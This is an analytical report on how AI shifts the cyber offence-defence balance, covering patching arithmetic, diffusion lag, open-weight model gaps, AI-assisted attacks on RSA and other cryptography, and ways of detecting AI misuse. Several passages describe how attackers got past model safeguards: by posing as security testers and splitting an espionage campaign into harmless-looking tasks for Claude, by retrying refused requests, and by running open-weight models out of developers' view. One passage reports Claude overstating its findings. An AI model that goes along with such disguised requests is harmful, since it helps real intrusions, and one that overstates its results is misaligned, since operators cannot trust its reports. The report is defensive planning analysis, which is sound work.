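A company with an average of 0.6 usable flaws is still at risk, since an attacker may need only one. If each flaw has the same independent chance of escaping the defenders, installing every patch cuts the average number of usable flaws by four-fifths, but cuts the chance of having at least one only by about half, from 96% to 45%. The company therefore still needs other defences besides patching.

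The formula is deliberately crude. It treats all flaws as equally dangerous and ignores timing, although a fix installed after an attack can't prevent it. It also leaves out intrusions that need no software flaw. A company with every patch installed can still lose its data if someone leaves a password in a public file. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details.

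### Why investment may favour attack first and defence later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) uses simple mathematical models to study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of land invasions and of cyberattacks that use software vulnerabilities, growing investment favoured the attacker at first and the defender once investment was high enough. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling. This is relevant to AI because using a system that does the work of a thousand analysts has much the same effect as investing in a thousand more analysts.

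For example, ten guards can't cover a long land border, so an invader who sends ten soldiers instead of one can cross in ten places. Once the defender has enough guards to cover the whole border, additional invaders no longer find gaps.

A simplified calculation gives the same pattern for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. On average, the attacker finds 100 × p flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − p of them. If every company installs every fix, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. As both sides search more, this number first rises, because defenders miss most of what the attacker finds. It peaks at 25 when each side finds half of the flaws, then falls because defenders have found most of what the attacker finds.

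The pattern changes when companies don't install all the fixes:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if companies install all fixes | If they install 80% | If they install 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If people install a share q of the fixes, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds a share 1/(2q) of the flaws. If q is 80%, that is about 63%. If q is 50% or less, the number never falls, however good the search becomes. The later phase, in which investment favours defence, therefore depends on people installing enough of the fixes.

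The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently and that the number of flaws stays at 100. Either assumption could fail. If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders who search first. Lohn also expects that AI may increase the amount of software in the world, and new software brings new flaws. A company that doubles its code every year might never come close to finding all of its flaws.

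### Attackers first, defenders later

Most forecasts follow the order in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, with attackers benefiting first and defenders later. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) recorded where AI was already in use at each stage of attack and defence. At that time, most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, while attacks on people, such as phishing and fake voices, were already happening on a large scale. Defenders had begun using AI to detect threats but had not widely used it to prioritise or repair flaws. The paper concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

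The National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2026. AI can help attackers do research, search for vulnerabilities and deceive victims in fewer steps and less time. Defenders' work is harder to speed up, because checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches require several teams to work together without disrupting anything. The National Academies think that continuous AI-driven defence, along with better testing and system design, could favour defenders in the longer term if investment and coordination continue.

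That condition makes the long-term forecast hard to prove wrong. If defenders never gain the advantage, its supporters can say that investment was too low. The forecast does have a historical parallel. The National Academies point to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Safer programming methods, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance followed, mostly after serious incidents. This history suggests that defenders do catch up, but perhaps only after heavy losses.

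A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, draws on a narrower precedent, the easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit that caused alarm in the 2000s. Attackers adopted them, but so did serious defenders, who used them to test their own systems. According to the commentary, AI is likely to follow the same course after a period in which it exposes some organisations before they can respond. But those tools needed a skilled person to direct them, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy by itself. A shortage of skilled attackers gave defenders time to adapt in the 2000s, but it may not do so with AI.

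Even those who stress the danger think the outcome is still open. CNAS argues that AI could strengthen attackers more than defenders, but that decisions about research and deployment can shape who eventually has the advantage. Chismon thinks agentic defence will take time and research, and advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means while they wait. The disagreement is mainly about how long the dangerous period will last and what would end it.

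Lohn goes further and rejects the idea of a single answer. He lists 44 ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict, some helping attackers, some helping defenders and some changing the contest without clearly favouring either. The formula for usable flaws supports his view, because the same AI made one invented company safer and the other less safe. Planners can still seek an answer for each system they protect. For a particular hospital or water company, most of the uncertainty may depend on a few facts it can check, such as how many fixes it installs and whether anyone reads its alerts.

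### Record patching and Project Dromos

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. Over the following months, software makers issued patches at record rates. Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. By early December there were signs that AI tools may have played a part in an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, but one suspected case is not enough to show that attacks have increased.

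Defenders may have got to the flaws first, which would fit with companies such as Anthropic giving selected defenders early access to strong models. Alternatively, attackers may have been slow to adopt AI, or their intrusions may have gone unnoticed. The number of patches is also a poor guide to how many organisations have installed them. In the formula's terms, record patching is evidence that d has risen, but not that q has. According to The Record, the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new vulnerabilities emerge faster than most organisations can fix them. An organisation that can install 50 fixes a month falls further behind if its suppliers start issuing 100.

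The UK government has provided some of the best evidence of what defenders can do on systems they control. In two pilots called Project Dromos, government teams used AI to search 548 code repositories, where programmers keep a project's files. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that the teams found 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. One could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government service. The government said it had fixed all the critical weaknesses and had found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352. It is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

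These results show that AI can find many weaknesses in real government software and that the owners can repair the worst of them, but not how much safer the government has become. The government has not published a breakdown by severity or department, so most of the weaknesses could be minor. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) refers to "potential" vulnerabilities. *When AI leaves the lab*, a government case study, describes 407 findings. Departments already knew about some of these and had guarded against them by other means, while others were new. Some of the AI models traced weaknesses from one service to another, which ordinary scanners can't do.

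The evidence would be much more useful if it included how many of the 1,352 weaknesses an ordinary scanner would have found, which would show what AI added. It would also be more useful if it included how many weaknesses the government's teams missed that a capable attacker would have found. A planner could estimate that number by giving a separate team the same code and a different AI model. If the separate team found 40 serious flaws and the government's teams had already found 36 of them, d would be about 90% for attackers like the separate team.

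Dromos also took place under favourable conditions. The departments had the code and could repair and deploy it themselves. A company that sells software to 10,000 customers can repair its code just as quickly, but each customer may then have to install the new version. The pilots are therefore good evidence about organisations that write and run their own software, but much weaker evidence about others.

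### Small organisations and old equipment

Putting three kinds of defender into the formula shows how far their prospects can differ. As before, the attacker goes from finding 30 flaws to finding 60, and defenders go from finding 90% of them to 99%. The installation rates are invented:

| Defender | Share of fixes installed | Usable flaws before | Usable flaws after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed bank | 98% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
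| Small manufacturer | 60% | 13.8 | 24.4 |
| Factory machine that nobody can patch | 0% | 30 | 60 |

The bank's risk halves, while the factory machine's doubles. An average across all three would hide this difference, which is the most important result, and so would a national forecast that AI will help "defenders". Attackers who want money can also choose their victims, so if banks become harder to rob, some gangs will move on to the manufacturer, raising its risk further.

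Attacks on small organisations can also harm others. Lohn points out that these organisations run much of the critical infrastructure, such as local water systems, and that attackers can use a small supplier to reach a larger customer. Small organisations also have the most to gain from AI that provides scarce expertise. A water company with no security staff benefits more from a competent AI adviser than a bank that already employs 200 specialists does.

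To get this benefit, somebody at the water company still has to buy the service, act on its advice and accept that the pumps may stop if an update goes wrong. Small organisations that rent their software online avoid part of this difficulty, because the supplier installs fixes for every customer at once. Such a business might have more of its fixes installed than a medium-sized firm that runs its own neglected servers. But it also depends heavily on the supplier, and one intrusion there could affect every customer.

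Old equipment is the hardest to defend. Its maker may have stopped issuing fixes or gone out of business, and some flaws are in the hardware, where they are difficult to repair. The NCSC news release *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left UK organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to uncover and exploit. Such equipment used to have some protection because few people had the knowledge or patience to study a 20-year-old industrial controller, but AI can supply the knowledge and the sustained effort.

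Better search doesn't protect a machine that can't be patched, so its owner has to replace it or change what can reach it. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC says that everyone has systems they can't patch, so network design will matter more. For example, a hospital can stop an old scanner from connecting to anything except the computer that stores its images. An intruder would then have to first take over that computer, which the hospital can patch and monitor.

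## Estimating how long defenders have

A hospital can cut an old scanner off from the rest of its network in an afternoon, but replacing the scanner may take years. Whether the hospital can safely wait depends on how soon attackers will be able to exploit the scanner's flaws.

### Diffusion lag and remediation time

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading AI model and a given class of attacker gaining access to it. The remediation time is how long a defender needs to fix or replace whatever the capability makes unsafe. If the remediation time is longer than the lag, the defender will be exposed for the difference.

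Suppose a leading model becomes able to break into two kinds of equipment at a water company, and criminals will have an equally good model in six months. The company needs one month to patch its internet-facing systems and 14 months to replace the industrial controls that run its pumps. If it starts both jobs immediately, it finishes the patches five months before criminals have the model and the controls eight months after. If it first takes two months to hear about the capability and agree a budget, the patches are still in time but the new controls are ten months late.

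The attackers' tools also improve during the work. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about eightfold in 14 months (2^(14/4.7) ≈ 7.9). By the time the company's controls start working, they will face much stronger AI than the company chose them to withstand when it ordered them.

### Doubling times

AISI estimated the figure of 4.7 months in February 2026 by fitting a curve to the time horizons of the best models since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result.

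Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately measured hacking time horizons with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For software tasks in general, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, and METR's own estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months.

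| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.7 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 3.4 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 5.5 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 7.9 times |
| METR, software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 15 times |

These five estimates cover different tasks, periods and success rates, so they are not directly comparable. Still, nearly all the recent ones are shorter than the older ones, and a planner who used the 2025 figure would expect less than half the growth implied by AISI's later figure. Even the later figure may underestimate growth, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above AISI's trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. The longest task in its collection takes an expert 12 hours,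 which leaves little room to measure more capable models.

A doubling time can also give a rough date for an attack that no model can yet carry out. If the attack would take an expert 40 hours and the best model can complete five-hour tasks, that length must double three more times, which would take about 14 months at 4.7 months per doubling or two years at eight months. This estimate assumes that the attack differs from the test tasks only in length, which is doubtful if it depends on staying hidden or deceiving people, and an eightfold increase in task length doesn't imply eight times as many attacks.

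Price also affects how long defenders have, because a capability that only a state can afford has not yet reached criminals. In July 2026, AISI compared the costs of two pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was much smaller in the other pair, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices.

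### The open-weight gap

The diffusion lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because attackers can use them from the day of release. AISI matches each new open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the gap at four to seven months.

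The lower figure comes from isolated tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the isolated tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. But ranges are closer to a real intrusion than isolated tasks are, so planners have some reason to think the practical gap is at the longer end.

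Whether the gap is shrinking depends on which earlier estimate is compared with AISI's July 2026 figure. In December 2025, AISI gave a figure of four to eight months, based on outside data. Its own tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The comparison with those tests is better because AISI did the testing both times, and it suggests that the gap has narrowed by two or three months. However, the July 2026 figure rests on only two open-weight models. Lyptus's estimate in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* falls in the same range, at 5.7 months for an earlier model, GLM-5.

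Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a freely downloadable equivalent between August and November. AISI warns against using its figures this way, because they measure how long open-weight developers took to match the models of late 2025 and early 2026, and a large jump could take longer to copy. The first test of the forecast was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. But it did better than GLM-5.2, so open-weight models were still advancing.

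When progress is faster, the same gap in months also means a larger gap in capability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about 60% as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure falls to about 41%. Faster progress therefore makes early access to the best models more valuable to defenders, but doesn't give them more time to use it.

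### From test scores to attackers

Some attackers will have a capability sooner than the open-weight gap suggests. A state that steals a closed model, or a criminal who finds a way past its filters, doesn't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Attackers can also get more out of the models they already have. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but retrying got past the refusals.

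Computing budgets can matter as much as model releases. Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million, and the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. An attacker who gives an old model five times as many tokens might therefore get it to match a newer model running on a small budget. Defenders can raise their budgets too, but planners who rely on tests with a tight token limit will expect a threat later than it arrives.

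The lag also varies by task. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 competitive with GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. GPT-5.5 was about two months older, so the lag for those tasks may already be very short.

Other attackers will take longer, because somebody has to build tools around a downloaded model, pay for the computers to run it and fit it into an operation that already makes money by other means. A gang that waits for someone else to sell a finished product could be a year behind the model's release. The planner therefore needs a separate lag for each actor profile. The open-weight gap is a reasonable starting point only for attackers who have the skill to use a downloaded model but can't get a better one.

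Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have caught up enough that restricting the best ones no longer matters much. In the invented case, he is nearly right about the pump controls, since six months covers less than half the work. But he is wrong about the internet-facing systems, because six months is more than enough to patch them if the flaws are known and the company has access to the fixes. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed models, which many small organisations can't do.

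### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had days to respond to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found the flaws while auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, and reported them privately. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked early, so attackers could start looking for them before website owners had fixes to install. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

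*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Working attacks therefore existed within five days of the fixes. A decoy has no defences to get past, so these intrusions show that the attack worked but not how many real websites were in danger. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by that date.

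The open-weight gap was irrelevant here because the researchers used models from companies that sell access to the public, and attackers could have bought much the same help. The fixes also gave attackers another way to find the flaws, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Attackers then had to write an attack before site owners installed the patch. If owners patched a fifth of the remaining vulnerable sites each day (an invented rate), about a third of the original number would still be vulnerable after five days. Limiting access to a site, as the BBC did, gives its owner more time but turns some visitors away.

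### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Encryption is at the other extreme. Replacing it can take a decade, and an attack can harm people who stopped using the old system years earlier. The usual planning rule comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca, who devised it for quantum computers, machines that could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary ones. His inequality is:

secrecy period + migration time > time until the capability arrives

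An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, so a message is safe only if it no longer needs to be secret by then.

Suppose a health service must keep records secret for ten years, needs five years to change its encryption, and expects the old encryption to be breakable in 12 years. Ten plus five is 15, so it will finish the change three years too late. Records it sends in the first two years will no longer be sensitive when the old encryption can be broken, but those it sends in the last three years of the change still will be. If the records had to stay secret for 20 years, even changing the encryption overnight would not protect those an eavesdropper had already copied.

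For the PHP flaws, the secrecy period is effectively zero, because an attacker can't use them against a website that has installed the fix. Mosca's inequality then reduces to comparing remediation time with diffusion lag. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, are closer to this case, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it. But a device that trusts one signing key for 25 years has a very long migration time.

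Planners have mostly assumed that the code-breaking threat will arrive with a large quantum computer, which would take years of visible engineering. An AI system that finds a better mathematical method could make the threat arrive sooner, without new hardware. The diffusion lag also differs between such a discovery and a skill. An attacker needs a comparable model to hack as well as the best one, but needs only a description of a new code-breaking method and enough computing power to run it. The lag can be years if the discoverers keep the method secret and nobody else finds it, or a day if it leaks.

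### What AI has found about RSA

RSA, one of the most widely used methods of encryption and digital signature, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Keys of 1,024 bits are obsolete, and 2,048 bits is a common modern size. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies that roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at a time. The result was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

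Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA in November. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) explains that in the first, two AI agents repeated a signature-forging attack that another group had demonstrated in September, and cut the computing needed for one forgery from 1,380 core-years to 391 (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments without anyone debugging by hand. The final computation took 3.2 days, compared with five months for the earlier group's experiment. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation, not from a new way of breaking RSA.

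The agents did not remove the attack's bottleneck. Before choosing what to forge, the attacker must get the signing device to sign about four billion numbers that the attacker chooses. A device that answered 1,000 requests a second would need 46 days, during which its owner might notice. A device that computes the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each message itself, rather than accepting numbers from outside, is not vulnerable to the attack as the researchers describe it. The attacker also never obtains the private key. DeepMind's agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device, whereas the September group used real hardware.

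DeepMind's second result could reduce the computation needed to factor many keys. The attacker would first do one large computation, about as much work as factoring a single key, after which each 1,024-bit key would take about a thirtieth of the usual computation. Factoring 100 keys would then take about as much computation as factoring 4.3 keys does now, but factoring just one would take no less. A single key takes an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, so even with this saving, the attack would be feasible mainly for states and the largest companies. Nobody has implemented the method yet, and the saving comes from a mathematical model.

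These findings threaten systems that still sign with 1,024-bit keys and let outsiders submit enormous numbers of chosen inputs. If the factoring method works, they also endanger old recorded messages that depend on 1,024-bit keys and still matter. For those messages, the arrival time in Mosca's inequality is now short, and migration cannot help. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure. The usual formula for the best known factoring method makes a 2,048-bit key roughly a billion times harder to factor than a 1,024-bit one, so a 30-fold reduction in difficulty hardly matters. Still, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) notes that the September attack lowered the estimated security of larger keys in some uses.

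### The statement of 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call.

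The agencies named no algorithm and did not describe the discoveries, so the threat could be immediate but limited to a few rich attackers, or still some way off for everyone. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites press reports that unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, and adds that "cracked" is the wrong word for what is known.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's advice that the discovery is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that secures much of the web. The NSA asked operators to look for these curves but accepted a larger curve and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. He also reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it on.

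Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the NSA's 2025 guidance already specified the same larger curve and RSA sizes, so the list would look much the same whether or not anyone had found an attack. This greatly weakens Valsorda's main clue. His better evidence is that the NSA now accepts a widely available mixture of old and new encryption it once advised against, but that indicates haste without identifying the weak algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one widely used 256-bit curve was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that need too much computation to carry out. On this evidence a weakness in 256-bit curves is plausible, but a planner should record it as an inference.

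Many people confused the discovery with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that the lattice research has no practical consequences for today's systems but does "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The NSA left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

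In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a researcher find an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme under consideration as a standard. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. Finding it took 60 hours and cost $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. A second result applied to only seven of the ten rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, and neither result affects a system in use.

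Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at cryptanalysis at an ideal moment, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and can discard the weak ones. That holds for HAWK, which nobody depends on yet. His point would be much less reassuring if AI found a serious flaw in a lattice standard after everyone had moved to it.

### Why "no immediate threat" can still mean "hurry"

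Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Mosca's inequality shows why these positions are compatible. A US executive order from June 2026 requires the most important government systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing encryption keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish the switch. If an agency uses the old encryption to send a message at the end of 2030, and the message must stay secret for ten years, the encryption must hold until the end of 2040. If the agency sends the message at the end of 2035, the encryption must hold until the end of 2045.

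If a planner thinks a common encryption algorithm could be broken in 2032, any message encrypted with it that must stay secret beyond then is already at risk once an eavesdropper has recorded it. Each month the agency cuts from its migration to a new algorithm protects another month of messages. The agencies can therefore sensibly ask for haste without declaring an emergency, even if nobody can decrypt anything today.

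Moving too fast can also cause harm. Soghoian compares the likely rush to fixing the year-2000 computer bug without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take down important systems. Some equipment can't change quickly, however much is spent. Hurst points out that military and intelligence users may have to keep equipment running for decades, and the NSA warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection now could mean replacing the hardware later.

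Migration time is the only term in Mosca's inequality that defenders largely control. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the episode has made the ability to change algorithms a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. If an organisation needs ten years to replace its encryption this time, but builds the new system so that an ordinary software update can change the algorithm, it might need only a month the next time AI finds a weakness.

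## Watching for the first real use

An estimate of how long defenders have can be wrong, so planners also look for evidence, rarely clear-cut, that attackers have already started. In May 2026 Google announced the first case it had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. It would have bypassed two-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The group's mistakes probably interfered with the plan, and Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its early discovery may have prevented the attack.

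Planners need to decide in advance what "use" means, because a planner who counts only successful attacks would leave this case out, while one who wants to know whether criminals have the capability would include it.

### What each source can show

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can read what users ask it to do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis of six sources of evidence, rates records of these requests as the clearest and most detailed. But each developer sees only the use of its own models, so if an attacker divides the work among several companies' models, each company sees only part of the attack. Developers also choose what to publish, and they may not know who the attacker is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist who attacked organisations for a month using only stolen API keys,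 the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Incident responders, who investigate a network after an attack, can find evidence of AI use whichever model the attacker used. Some malicious programs send requests to a language model as they run, which reveals that AI was involved. Occasionally, investigators get into the attacker's servers and find the instructions given to the AI. Usually they have only logs and leftover code, and they may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code. Many victims never investigate that far, and the US Department of Justice has found that only 15% of cybercrime gets reported to law enforcement.

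Criminal forums show which tools are for sale and what buyers think of them. A study of forum conversations from January to July 2025 found criminals generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks. Two months later, Anthropic caught a state-sponsored group using AI for most of an espionage campaign. The forums had contained no warning because skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods there. Sellers also exaggerate, so an advertisement for an AI hacking tool is weak evidence that the tool works.

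Decoy servers have no legitimate users, so nearly any attempt to break in is suspicious, and researchers can record each step. Decoys revealed the attacks on PHP in October. They can also catch attackers who run their own models, although researchers still have to distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary automated script. Decoys are best at catching attackers who scan the whole internet, since a spy who wants one ministry's files has little reason to touch them.

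Intelligence agencies can combine victims' reports with intercepted messages and informants' accounts, so they may learn of an attack while a state is still preparing it. They often can't publish the evidence without exposing how they got it, so a water company may receive a warning it can't check.

These sources have different limitations, so a case that appears in two of them is much better supported than a case that appears in only one. Google, for example, compares the records of its Gemini models with malicious code from real incidents.

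### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) presents the largest public set of developer records. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations.

They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding marks for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Because they added the marks instead of multiplying them, an account with working malware but no known victim could still score highly. This avoids the false zero that FEMA's formula gives an unused capability, but the score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

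The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring gives such activities a high weight.

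The accounts were not a random sample of attackers. Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had noticed and that had enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in the share of risky accounts. If Anthropic had become better at spotting live intrusions, that share would have grown even if attackers had changed nothing. The study is therefore strong evidence that some attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, but it doesn't reliably show how many were.

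### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows that a developer can see things about an attack that a victim can't. It describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, disclosed in November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

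The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate can't fully account for work that the operators did outside Claude. It also doesn't show how much they could have achieved without AI, which a planner needs to know to judge the uplift. The operators had to check Claude's results because it reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

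The group relied mostly on common open-source hacking tools. A victim examining its own network would have found familiar tools working unusually fast, while Anthropic could see that a model was directing them. Guru and colleagues later gave the campaign the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. The campaign was unusual because its software let the AI carry out one step after another. According to Anthropic, this way of working had spread by August 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals.

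### When attackers run the model themselves

If the group had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, no developer would have had records of the requests. Investigators would have had to infer the AI's role from what it did on victims' networks.

If attackers move away from commercial services, counting bans can make a growing threat look like a shrinking one. Suppose 100 attackers use AI, 80 of them through commercial services, and developers catch and ban half of those 80, or 40 attackers. A year later, 200 attackers use AI, but only 60 go through commercial services, and developers again ban half, or 30. The number of bans has fallen by a quarter while the number of attackers has doubled.

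*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three reasons why attackers might switch from commercial to open-weight models: open-weight models may become about as cost-effective, commercial safeguards may become too strict, or most attacks may not need the best models. Stricter safeguards can therefore reduce misuse of a commercial model while making the remaining misuse harder to see. The switch is not complete, since one of the most prominent attack tools of late 2026 still uses commercial models.

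Developers should have a better view of the newest capabilities than of those that have already spread, unless someone steals the model itself. Open-weight models trail the leaders by several months, so an attacker who needs the very best model still has to buy or steal access to a closed one, or get it by deception.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In late September 2026, nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for authorised security testing that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit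 them. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for further work.

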